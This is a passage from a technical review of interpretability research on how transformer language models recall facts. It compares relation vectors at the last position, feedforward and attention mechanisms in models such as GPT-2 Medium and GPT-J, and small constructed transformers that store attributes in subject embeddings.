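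*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested when such information controls the output by replacing the vector at the last position in Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two Llama 3 models. When a vector from a prompt about Japan's language was inserted into a prompt about France's capital, the models tended to answer "French". At the most effective layer, 79 to 86 percent of such replacements, across several kinds of relation, made the model apply the new relation to the original subject. At most 11 percent made it give the other prompt's answer, such as "Japanese".

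In Agarwal's experiments, the relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. The subject's identity was available much earlier at its own position, where replacing the vector changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases even in the early layers. A probe there could have detected the subject long before it had any influence at the last position.

These replacements show that the models use relation information at the last position, but not whether it works by selection or addition. A new relation vector could redirect later heads to a different attribute of France, raise the scores of all languages, or do both.

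## Feedforward relation vectors at the last position

In Pythia 2.8B, feedforward layers at the last position raise the scores of many possible answers at once. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give these layers a larger role. They argue that in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, attention brings the subject's name to the last position, and a feedforward layer then converts the name into the answer by adding a vector that also works for other subjects.

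### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues' main example is a prompt that asks for the capital of France, gives the answer "Paris", and then asks for the capital of Poland. They projected the residual stream at the last position onto the vocabulary after every layer. The projections were nonsense up to layer 11 (counting from 0). The top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. "Poland" was still the top token after layer 19's attention output, so that layer's feedforward output must have made "Warsaw" the top token.

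Merullo and colleagues compare this to a program that passes the argument "Poland" to a function that returns capitals. In most of the models they tested, from GPT-2 small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the subject likewise rose before the answer overtook it. The same pattern appeared when the task was to capitalize a word or put a verb in the past tense. The answer typically overtook the subject about two thirds of the way through the network.

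### Moving the vector to an unrelated prompt

To test whether the feedforward output acts like a function, Merullo and colleagues saved the output from the Poland prompt as a vector $\mathbf{o}$ and inserted it into new prompts. These prompts repeated a meaningless pattern, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", and nothing in the prompt suggests capitals. When the researchers replaced the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23 with $\mathbf{o}$, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

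They ran the same test on many other words, with a separate saved vector for each task:

| Task | Right answer ranked first | No real effect | No real effect on a different kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 21.3% | 37% | 20% (US states) |
| Capitalizing a word | 53.5% | 4% | 5% (words other than colors) |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% (irregular verbs) |

The vectors usually helped even when the right answer didn't rank first. For countries, the capital's average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd. These ranks come from averaging reciprocals (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), which gives the most weight to the highest-ranked answers. The 21.3 percent of capitals that ranked first account for nearly two thirds of the final average, so a typical capital probably ranked lower than 3rd.

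Merullo and colleagues suspect that the vector often failed on countries because GPT-2 Medium associated those countries only weakly with their capitals. In most failures, the country's own name remained the top prediction, but sometimes a wrong city replaced it, such as "Vienna" for Armenia.

The replacement also removes the normal effect of the six feedforward layers, and that alone could help. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of correct answers. Undoing this effect raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.53 to 25.93 percent.

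A further experiment on capitalization controls for this. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was 41 percent for the full model and 4.5 percent with the top third of the feedforward layers removed. Putting the saved vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5 percent, while subtracting the vector instead lowered it to zero. So the vector itself matters, at least for capitalization.

The results for facts are less certain in larger models. In GPT-J, a saved vector worked very well for capitalizing words but had only a very weak positive effect for naming capital cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may use a less general solution, or that they may have intervened at the wrong layers.

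### Recall, copying and one-to-one relations

If late feedforward layers retrieve facts, removing them should do less harm when the answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues tested this with questions about the colors of objects. In one version, the worked example's answer was "Silver", so the model had to change "brown" in the prompt to "Brown". In the other, the example's answer was "silver", so the model could copy "brown" unchanged.

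They then removed feedforward layers from the top down. Removing 24 lowered BLOOM's accuracy by 17 percent when the model could copy the answer and by 73 percent, to 1 percent, when it had to change the answer (both drops are apparently in percentage points). The pattern was similar for capitals. When the prompt stated that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, the projections in GPT-2 Medium reached "Warsaw" by layer 16 without passing through "Poland".

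So the upper feedforward layers matter more for recall than for copying, but this doesn't show that they convert names into answers. Attention could deliver a weak signal for "Warsaw" that these layers then strengthen. Removing a whole feedforward layer presumably also changes the vectors at the subject, which later attention heads read.

Merullo and colleagues tested six more tasks, three of them one-to-one. Two of these, forming opposites such as "unable" and forming third-person verbs such as "becomes", showed the pattern in which the subject rises first and the answer follows. Forming noun plurals mostly did not. In the other three tasks, several subjects can share an answer. For example, Spanish is an official language of many countries. The subject's name hardly rose in these tasks, although the model answered the language questions with 71.2 percent accuracy.

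This limit matters for the Beats Music example because Apple owns other companies too. But the evidence for the limit comes from projections, which show only whether the name becomes readable as a token. A feedforward layer could promote languages or companies even if the subject's name never ranks near the top of the projected tokens.

### Name or attribute

In the extraction account of Geva and colleagues, attention delivers the attribute, whereas in GPT-2 Medium it appears to deliver only the name. Merullo and colleagues discuss that account and write that it is "unclear how and when these mechanisms interact". The two studies differ in several ways that could produce different results:

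| | Merullo and colleagues | Geva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
| Prompts | One worked example, then a question about a capital or word form | CounterFact sentences with many relations and no example |
| Vector projected | The whole residual stream | The output of one attention or feedforward layer |
| Main intervention | Replacing feedforward outputs | Blocking attention |

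Both descriptions can fit the same computation because the two groups project different vectors. Suppose the residual stream gives "Poland" a score of 10 and "Warsaw" a score of 4 (invented values). An attention layer then adds 1 to "Poland" and 3 to "Warsaw", more than to any other token. Geva and colleagues would count this as an extraction event, but "Poland" still leads by 11 to 7. If a feedforward layer then adds 5 to every capital, "Warsaw" overtakes "Poland" with a score of 12, and Merullo and colleagues would say the feedforward layer applied the function.

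A feedforward layer that raises the score of every capital city might not count as an extraction event, because "Warsaw" might not be the top token in its output. The lower rate of feedforward extraction events in GPT-2 XL could therefore understate how much these layers help.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether the name becomes visible. Lv and colleagues studied capitals in GPT-2 small without worked examples. When the prompt ended "the capital of France is", the country's probability in the projection at layer 9 could reach 50 percent. When it ended "France's capital is", the probability was only 5 percent, and "located" had a higher probability. The heads that mattered most were largely the same for both wordings. Many CounterFact prompts put the subject first, so the name might be hard to see there even if the heads carry it.

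### Why a fixed vector can't choose the city

A vector that is the same for every subject can't by itself explain why the model answers "Beijing" for China and "Warsaw" for Poland. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual stream at the last position before the model adds $\mathbf{o}$, and let $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the output matrix's row for token $t$. If no later layer intervenes, and leaving out normalization, the score of $t$ is

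$$z_t = \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{o}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the subject. To see how a change of subject affects the choice between the two cities, compare the gap between their scores in the two prompts:

$$(z_{\text{Beijing}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}})_{\text{China}} - (z_{\text{Beijing}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}})_{\text{Poland}} = (\mathbf{e}_{\text{Beijing}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{Warsaw}})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_{\text{China}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{Poland}})$$

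The vector $\mathbf{o}$ has cancelled out. Whatever makes the model prefer Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland must already be in $\mathbf{x}$ or come from later layers. The following invented scores show how this can work:

| | Beijing | Warsaw | China | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China prompt, before $\mathbf{o}$ | 6 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Poland prompt, before $\mathbf{o}$ | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
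| Added by $\mathbf{o}$ | +5 | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| China prompt, after $\mathbf{o}$ | 11 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Poland prompt, after $\mathbf{o}$ | 6 | 11 | 1 | 8 |

Adding $\mathbf{o}$ changes the top prediction from the country to its capital in both prompts, although it raises both cities' scores by the same amount. If $\mathbf{x}$ gave both cities a score of 4 in the China prompt, adding $\mathbf{o}$ would raise both to 9, leaving them tied.

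A real vector saved from the Poland prompt might favor Warsaw. If it added 7 to the score for "Warsaw" and 5 to the score for "Beijing", the model would still answer "Beijing" for China, by 11 to 8. But if $\mathbf{x}$ only slightly favors the right city, a small bias in the saved vector can change the answer. This might be why the model gave Vienna as Armenia's capital.

In the experiment with meaningless prompts, Merullo and colleagues replaced six feedforward layers, so the final vector is

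$$\mathbf{x}_N^{23} = \underbrace{\mathbf{x}_N^{17} + \sum_{k=18}^{23}\mathbf{a}_N^{k}}_{\text{can vary with the subject}} + \;6\,\mathbf{o}$$

The feedforward layers after layer 17 now have constant outputs, so they can't look up Beijing. The information that favors Beijing must either be in the residual stream by layer 17 or come from the attention heads in layers 18 to 23, which can still attend to the word "China" in the prompt. These heads could be delivering the attribute as the extraction account describes, so the success of the saved vector is not evidence against that account.

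Some information about the capital was evidently available without the saved vector. The prompt gave no hint about capitals, yet the unaltered model ranked the right capital about 10th out of some 50,000 tokens by the reciprocal measure.

### Three explanations for the transfer

The derivation does not explain how $\mathbf{x}$ comes to favor Beijing. One possibility is category promotion, in which the model has already retrieved information specific to Beijing and $\mathbf{o}$ raises the scores of capitals in general. The early layers at "China" or the later attention heads would then store the fact, and the feedforward layer at the last position would only help the model answer with a capital instead of a country.

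Another possibility is a shared offset. The vectors for capitals might differ from those for their countries by roughly the same vector $\mathbf{d}$, as in the word2vec embeddings of the title, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives approximately "queen". If this holds in the output matrix, then $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Beijing}} \approx \mathbf{e}_{\text{China}} + \mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Warsaw}} \approx \mathbf{e}_{\text{Poland}} + \mathbf{d}$, so

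$$(\mathbf{e}_{\text{Beijing}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{Warsaw}})\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx (\mathbf{e}_{\text{China}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{Poland}})\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

A vector that represents only "China" would then favor Beijing over Warsaw even though no layer had retrieved the capital, because the association would be stored in the geometry of the output matrix. In the invented example, $\mathbf{x}$ favors China over Poland by 7 and Beijing over Warsaw by 5, which fits a rough offset but not an exact one.

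A third explanation is that the feedforward output is partly specific to the subject. In an ordinary prompt about China, the layer might add one part that promotes capitals and another that promotes Beijing. The part shared by all countries would explain why the vector from the Poland prompt transfers, and the missing subject-specific part would help explain why the transfer often fails. A successful transfer shows that a common vector can help produce the right capital, but not that the model adds the same vector for every country.

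Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, provide evidence of shared offsets in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. They took the vectors for names such as "Athens", "Greece" and "China" from separate sentences and checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 47 percent with the model's unaltered vectors and 80 percent when they first multiplied the vectors by the summed value-output matrices of 80 "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of earlier words.

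This suggests that the offset is clearest in a part of the vector space that encodes meaning, and that other information obscures it elsewhere. Cutting the transformation down to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions didn't reduce accuracy. But Feucht and colleagues did the arithmetic outside the model, so their result shows that the geometry would support a shared offset, but doesn't show that the model adds one when it recalls a capital.

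Lv and colleagues looked for a fixed vector in ordinary prompts. They used 15 countries and 15 wordings, and approximated each feedforward output in GPT-2 small as a sum of three parts:

$$\mathbf{m}^{\ell} \approx \mathbf{b}^{\ell} + \sum_h w^{\ell,h}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell-1}$$

The vector $\mathbf{b}^{\ell}$ and the numbers $w$ are the same for every prompt, so the approximation lets a feedforward layer strengthen or weaken what it receives and add a constant, but not look up a different answer for each country. When Lv and colleagues substituted the approximations for the real outputs, the model's predictions changed little. The right capital's average score was 13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other. Much of what the feedforward layers in GPT-2 small do for capitals therefore doesn't require a subject-specific lookup.

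At layer 10, where the capital overtakes the country, the constant vector pointed almost exactly from the country toward the capital within the plane spanned by their output rows, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 means the same direction). The whole feedforward output was less well aligned, at 0.361.

Only two dimensions remain after the projection, so for a single country a random direction would reach an alignment of 0.946 about one time in ten. In GPT-2 Medium, the best-aligned layer reached only 0.661, which would happen by chance about one time in four. The similarity also doesn't measure how large the vector is in those two dimensions. It isn't evidence for a shared offset over category promotion either, because any vector that raises capitals and lowers countries by suitable amounts would point the same way.

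Other experiments could separate the three explanations:

- To test for a shared offset, researchers could put a scaled copy of the output row for "China" at the last position, block attention to the subject in later layers, and add $\mathbf{o}$. If "Beijing" still wins, the output matrix's geometry is enough. If it doesn't, but wins with the normal vector, the model must have retrieved more than the name.
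- To test for subject-specific outputs, they could swap the feedforward outputs of China and Poland in ordinary questions about capitals. If these outputs carry the choice of city, the model should shift toward "Warsaw" for China. If they only promote capitals or add a shared offset, little should change.

The swap is a more informative version of the transfer Merullo and colleagues tried, because it leaves the question intact and doesn't depend on whether a meaningless prompt makes the model retrieve anything about China.

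### Relation vectors that act through later layers

A fixed vector can also affect the choice of answer by changing what later layers do. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from attention heads. They gave GPT-J prompts with several examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last position. To find the heads that carry the task, they inserted these averages into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the right answer gained. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs from the ten most influential heads:

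$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{task}} = \sum_{(\ell,h)\,\in\,\text{top 10}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\ell,h}_{\text{task}}$$

With the capitals vector added at layer 9, GPT-J gave the right capital 83.2 percent of the time when the prompt contained only a country. This figure covers only countries it could answer correctly when given ten examples. Across six tasks, function vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

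Projected onto the vocabulary, the capitals vector favors "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so it promotes a category of answers to some extent, but it also does something else. Todd and colleagues constructed other vectors that favored the same tokens to nearly the same degree. For capitals, one that matched the top 100 tokens reached 58.1 percent accuracy, and one that matched the whole vocabulary reached 29.0 percent. For antonyms, the vector that matched the top 100 tokens reached 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

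Antonyms also show why a function vector can't always be an offset. If adding $\mathbf{v}$ to "big" gave "small" and adding it to "small" gave "big", then

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{big}} + \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{e}_{\text{big}}$$

so $\mathbf{v}$ would have to be zero. The antonym vector nevertheless works, which means that later layers must respond to it differently depending on the word.

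Function vectors work in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, whereas the feedforward vectors in GPT-2 Medium work best in late layers. A vector that directly changes the scores should still work near the output, but one that later layers use to retrieve the answer needs enough layers after it. Both kinds count as relation vectors because each promotes answers to one relation for many subjects, but only the late kind is limited by the fact that a fixed vector can't determine which city is the answer.

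The difference may help explain the weak result for capitals in GPT-J. A function vector added at layer 9 produced most of the capitals, while a late feedforward vector barely helped. GPT-J may rely more on a signal that triggers retrieval than on a direct conversion from country to capital. The two tests used different prompts and selected their examples differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

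*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* moved whole hidden states instead of a single added vector. In Mistral-7B, the researchers took the hidden states at the last position of one prompt, from the first layer up to a chosen layer, and transplanted them into a prompt about a different subject and relation. The model should answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's subject if only the relation transfers, and repeat the first prompt's answer if the subject transfers too.

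| Relation and end layer of the transplant | New subject's answer | First prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, layers 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| Capital, layers 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Product's company, layers 9–17 | 82.3% | 8.5% |
| Product's company, layers 18–32 | 2.9% | 92.9% |

Up to about layer 17, then, the last position holds the relation but little subject information that affects the answer. The transplant also overwrites anything the position had collected about its own subject, so later layers must be able to retrieve the necessary information from the subject tokens. This matches the order of transfer in the extraction account, but the later heads could be retrieving either the subject's name or its attribute.

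The relation vectors also worked in ordinary questions. When a prompt asked for something else about a company, inserting the vector for "chief executive" made Mistral name the right person in 79.5 percent of cases. Linear maps from subject to chief executive had failed almost completely in GPT-J. The two models differ, but the contrast is consistent with the vector starting a retrieval process that need not be linear.

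Information about the relation appeared at the last position before information about the subject only for factual questions. For word forms such as the past tense, information about the subject was there from the first layer, and the relation's effect grew later. That order resembles the one in GPT-2 Medium, where two of the three main tasks concern word forms. For capitals, the order in GPT-2 Medium may be partly an artifact of projection, which showed "Poland" but could have missed the relation. Layer 19's input must already contain some information about the relation, because otherwise the layer couldn't promote capitals for one relation and languages for another.

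### The relation's share in recall

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows*, argue that earlier research focused too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL but added noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. Restoring feedforward outputs at the last position raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points across layers. At every other position, the average was at most 0.06 points.

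To measure an attributes rate for each relation, they then collected 200 possible answers from Wikidata and counted how many of the top 50 tokens at the last position were among them. In GPT-2 XL, the rate rose until layer 36 and then levelled off. Blocking feedforward outputs lowered it much more than blocking attention outputs. At the last position, the model therefore builds up answers that fit the relation, mainly through its feedforward layers.

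Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracts the final answer from these accumulated attributes. They report that the lists for the relations contained 68 percent of GPT-2 XL's correct answers and 83 percent of GPT-J's. These figures measure how often a list of 200 items includes the right answer, not how much the relation contributes to recall. For example, finding "Poland" on a list of countries and "Warsaw" on a list of capitals doesn't show what made the model choose Warsaw.

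Their editing experiments are better evidence of how the two positions divide the work. ROME edits a feedforward layer at the last subject position. Liu and colleagues instead edited layer 36 of GPT-2 XL at the last position, with and without an added constraint that protects facts about other subjects. All three edits succeeded for the target fact in 100 percent of cases, but they did different kinds of damage:

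| Edit | Same relation, other subjects preserved | Same subject, other relations preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last subject position | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| Last position, no constraint | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| Last position, with constraint | 68.6% | 78.5% |

An edit at the subject often changed unrelated facts about the same person. For example, after an edit made the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen, the model also gave British answers to other questions about him. An unconstrained edit at the last position instead changed the model's answers about other people's citizenship. So the feedforward layer's input at the last position seems to differ more between relations than between subjects, which would be consistent with the layer adding nearly the same vector for every subject.

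The constraint largely separated the subjects, so the input must also contain information about them. Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed at a place where the model doesn't normally store the fact, so these results are better evidence of what the layer can distinguish than of what it normally retrieves.

### Ways to reconcile the two accounts

The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is to suppose that attention delivers both the name and some of the attribute. Lv and colleagues found that head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small appears to do this. It attends mainly to the country, and the more it attends, the more its output favors the country's name (a correlation of 0.77). Its value-output matrix also maps some countries to their capitals, even when applied to only the country's bare embedding. The residual stream could therefore weakly favor the right capital before a feedforward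 layer promotes capitals over countries.

Lv and colleagues also argue that the feedforward layer in layer 9 amplifies head 8's contribution. In their approximation, however, the head's coefficient is only 0.08, so the layer adds back 8 percent of the head's output. Another head has a coefficient of −0.64, so the layer cancels 64 percent of that head's output. If these numbers are right, suppressing competing information may matter more than amplifying the name.

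Merullo and colleagues suggest that the mechanism depends on whether the early layers can enrich the subject. If they can't, attention would copy only the subject's name, and later feedforward layers would have to produce the answer. Conversion at the last position would then be a fallback. This is plausible for word forms, where the "subject" may be any verb, but less plausible for capitals. In GPT-J, linear maps from a country's middle-layer vector recovered most capitals, so information about the capital seems to be available at the country's own position.

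The mechanism could also depend on the relation. A country and its capital are closely associated and nearly always paired one to one, so a shared offset might be enough. But a company can have several products, and a model would need a different offset for each one unless their vectors were nearly identical. Lv and colleagues found a similar constant vector for products and their developers in GPT-2 small, with a cosine similarity of 0.635. However, their 14 examples included only one product per company, such as the iPhone for Apple, so they don't show whether the mechanism works when several subjects share an answer.

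## Small transformers built to recall facts

A model might use a particular mechanism for recall because the task allows no other. Two theoretical papers from 2026 help check whether this is the case. They specify the weights of very small transformers that recall facts without error, so every step of the computation is known.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* uses a task with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation randomly assigns every subject a different attribute, and all relations share the same pool of $N$ attributes. The model receives one token for the subject and one for the relation, and has to predict the attribute. It therefore never has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one subject or work out a relation from a phrase such as "is owned by".

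### Storing every answer in the subject's embedding

The construction gives each attribute $a$ a code $\mathbf{v}_a$, a list of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are all 1 or −1. Codes of this length exist for which the dot product of any two is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself, so the output step can tell them apart. A subject's embedding is a stack of the codes for all its answers, one block per relation. The embedding of relation $j$ contains only the number $j$:

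$$\mathbf{x}_s = (\mathbf{v}_{g_1(s)}, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_{g_R(s)},\, 0), \qquad \mathbf{r}_j = (\mathbf{0}, \ldots, \mathbf{0},\, j)$$

Here $g_j(s)$ is the subject's attribute for relation $j$. An attention head gives the two tokens equal weight and writes their sum to the last position. The resulting vector contains all of the subject's attributes and the number of the relation, but the attribute for that relation has not yet been selected.

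A feedforward network does this with a gate. For each block $\ell$ it computes a penalty $p_\ell$, which is zero for the requested relation and at least 2 for every other. It then replaces each entry $v$ of the block with

$$\max(0,\, v - p_\ell) - \max(0,\, -v - p_\ell), \qquad p_\ell = 2\,|j - \ell|$$

If the penalty is zero, the result is $v$. If it is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because $v$ is 1 or −1. Adding the blocks leaves only the code of the requested answer.

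Take four invented people. Ana was born in Paris and works in Rome, and Ben was born in Rome and works in Paris. Cho was born in Oslo and works in Lima, and Dev was born in Lima and works in Oslo. With only four cities, codes of two entries are enough: Paris is (1, 1), Rome is (1, −1), Oslo is (−1, 1) and Lima is (−1, −1). The model answers the question of where Ana works as follows:

| | Birthplace block | Workplace block | Relation number |
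|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Ana" | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Embedding of "works in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sum at the last position | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0 | |
| After the gate | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | |

The output (1, −1) has a dot product of 2 with Rome, 0 with Paris and Lima, and −2 with Oslo, so the model answers "Rome". The feedforward network stores no information about Ana or Rome. The same network works for Ben, whose embedding is (1, −1, 1, 1, 0), so it acts as a selector rather than a key-value memory.

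The embedding needs $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions and the network needs on the order of $R\log N$ neurons, so doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries to each block. The facts don't take less space overall, because there are $N$ such embeddings. The construction moves them out of the network's weights and into a table, from which the model reads one row per token. The network has two hidden layers, one for the penalties and one for the gate, whereas a feedforward layer in GPT-2 has only one hidden layer.

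### One attention head per relation

Attention heads can select the attribute instead, with no feedforward network and almost the same embeddings. Each relation has its own head, whose value matrix copies only that relation's block. At the last position, the head attends to the subject if the prompt contains the head's relation. Otherwise it attends to the prompt's relation token, whose blocks are all zero. For a prompt about where Ana works, the birthplace head attends to "works in" and contributes (0, 0), while the workplace head attends to "Ana" and contributes (1, −1).

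A language model probably stores too many relations to reserve a head for each. The paper also describes a version that needs only two heads in each of $1 + \log_2 R$ layers, or five layers for 16 relations. The first layer copies all the answers to the last position. Each later layer erases half of the remaining blocks, and one binary digit of the relation's number determines which half.

A probe that reads attributes from the subject's vector can't distinguish the attention and feedforward versions, because that vector contains the same answers in both. In the feedforward version, the attention head moves all of the subject's answers to the last position whatever the relation, while the attention version has one head per relation and moves only the answer for the requested relation.

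### What training found when attention was fixed

To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations. Each model had a single attention head that always gave the tokens equal weight, followed by an ordinary feedforward layer. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at random values, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights.

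Models with learned embeddings memorized every fact for every number of relations once they had at least 128 dimensions, while models with frozen embeddings needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. When the researchers fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects, $N$, the smallest sufficient dimension $d$ grew with $\log N$ for learned embeddings, as the construction predicts. For frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to $N$ when the feedforward layer had 64 neurons and to $\sqrt{N}$ when it had $4d$ neurons. Both frozen-embedding results make sense if the number of feedforward weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, since the number of weights is proportional to $64d$ with 64 neurons and to $4d^2$ with $4d$ neurons.

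Given enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation could recover the attribute almost perfectly from the learned embeddings of held-out subjects. When the researchers altered an embedding to change one answer, the model's prediction changed for that relation and mostly stayed the same for the others.

In the most convincing test, the researchers drew new random facts, computed subject embeddings that encoded them in the same way as before, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without further training, while the control models stayed near chance. A feedforward layer that had memorized the original pairs could not have recalled the new ones.

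Models with too few dimensions also failed in a characteristic way. They often gave another attribute of the right subject, such as Ana's birthplace instead of her workplace:

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that name another attribute of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

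If wrong answers were random, only 0.37 percent of them would name another of the subject's attributes. At similar accuracy, the models with learned embeddings made this error far more often, as expected if they hold all the answers together and the gate fails to separate them.

The trained models share the construction's main features but not its exact encoding. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction would use 1,153 dimensions, about nine times as many as the trained models needed, so the learned embeddings must store the answers in fewer dimensions than separate blocks do.

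The experiment doesn't show that training favors feedforward selection, because the attention weights were fixed and couldn't depend on the relation. Runs with learned attention gave similar results, but a model with one head still can't dedicate a head to each relation.

The researchers also looked for stored answers in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For facts about people, a linear probe at the last subject position had an average mean reciprocal rank of 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Names in these models usually span several tokens, so the layers would have to assemble the stack of answers. In the enrichment account, early feedforward layers do this. The evidence from pretrained models is only correlational and is consistent with either way of selecting an answer.

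### A relation head and a subject head

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) analyzes a one-layer model with attention heads but no feedforward layer. Each training text is about one subject and contains a relation token among random filler tokens, followed by a separator. The model has to predict the attribute after the separator. Every token has its own dimension, so a head can raise or lower each token's score independently.

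In their construction, the relation head attends to the most recent relation token and adds one point to every attribute of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and subtracts one point from every attribute that doesn't belong to it. A third head predicts the rest of the text. The table shows the scores when the question is the Colosseum's country, along with a variant in which the subject head adds points instead:

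| | Italy | Greece | Roman | Gothic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject head that lowers other subjects' attributes | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Subject head that raises the subject's attributes | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum with this head instead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in Pythia 2.8B, the answer emerges only from the sum, although Pythia's subject heads work more like the variant.

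Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-head model on 256 subjects and eight relations with 32 possible answers each. One head learned to attend to the relation and another to the subject, and their outputs closely matched the construction. A different random initialization could instead produce the variant in which the subject head raises scores. The two versions' scores differ by exactly one point for every attribute, so they rank the attributes identically.

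With 2,048 subjects and larger heads, the outputs matched the construction much less closely, although the model still recalled the facts perfectly. Perfect recall therefore doesn't show which mechanism a model has learned, even in a network this small.

The paper mainly covers prompts without a relation token, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". The model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it could answer such prompts about the other half. The subject head's stored associations hardly changed, while the relation head learned to read the attributes in the examples.

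Vasudeva and colleagues prove that one or two steps of gradient descent on each set of weights are enough for this change, under certain assumptions about the data. The proof starts from the constructed weights, so it doesn't show that the original training leads to them.

### When relations share answers

Vasudeva and colleagues use a task in which each attribute belongs to only one relation. Without this condition, adding scores can fail. For Ana, the relation head would raise the scores of all four cities whether the question was about her birthplace or her workplace. The subject head would not lower the scores of Paris or Rome, so the two would tie.

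No other choice of fixed scores solves the problem, for the same reason that a model can't identify athletes by adding up first names and surnames. Paris would have to score higher than Rome for Ana's birthplace and Ben's workplace, and lower than Rome for Ana's workplace and Ben's birthplace. But the same four contributions, from Ana, Ben, birthplace and workplace, go into each pair of questions, so Paris's total lead over Rome must be the same for both pairs.

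Some step must therefore combine subject and relation non-linearly. This could be a feedforward gate or relation-dependent attention to the subject. Real relations can have this structure too, since places of birth and places of death are both cities. The additive mechanism found in Pythia can't handle such cases unless one contribution depends on the other.

If relations are one-to-one and share no answers, the task can be even easier. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives each subject and relation its own code and builds each attribute's embedding from the two. Adding the codes for "Poland" and "capital" then gives "Warsaw" directly, without selection or a feedforward layer. This is an exact version of the shared offset that might explain how GPT-2 Medium recalls capitals.

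### What the task leaves open

The task doesn't determine where the facts are stored either. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied one-layer transformers with fixed random embeddings and separate answers for each relation. They proved that such a model can recall every fact if it has enough attention weights or enough feedforward weights, and that the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

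*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a case in which the feedforward network does store the facts. The researchers inserted a ready-made network into a one-layer transformer, trained the transformer to use it, and then swapped in a network with different facts. The transformer then recalled the new facts with over 99 percent accuracy. In the transfer experiment on learned embeddings, by contrast, the new facts came from new embeddings and the feedforward layer stayed the same. Each result depends on the model's design. In the swapping experiment, the researchers had removed the residual connections and fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices.

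Where facts are stored matters more for questions with several steps, such as who the mother of Ana's wife is. If the facts are in the embeddings, Ana's embedding encodes who her wife is, but the wife's own embedding isn't in the prompt. Ana's embedding would therefore have to include the answers to two-step questions, 256 of them for 16 relations. A feedforward memory in a later layer could look up the wife's mother, but in the paper's construction it needs on the order of $NR$ neurons.

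If the model writes out the wife's name first, her embedding becomes available and the small selector is enough. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports that one-layer models had near-perfect accuracy on four-step questions with 16 relations when they wrote out the intermediate answers. Without the intermediate answers, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

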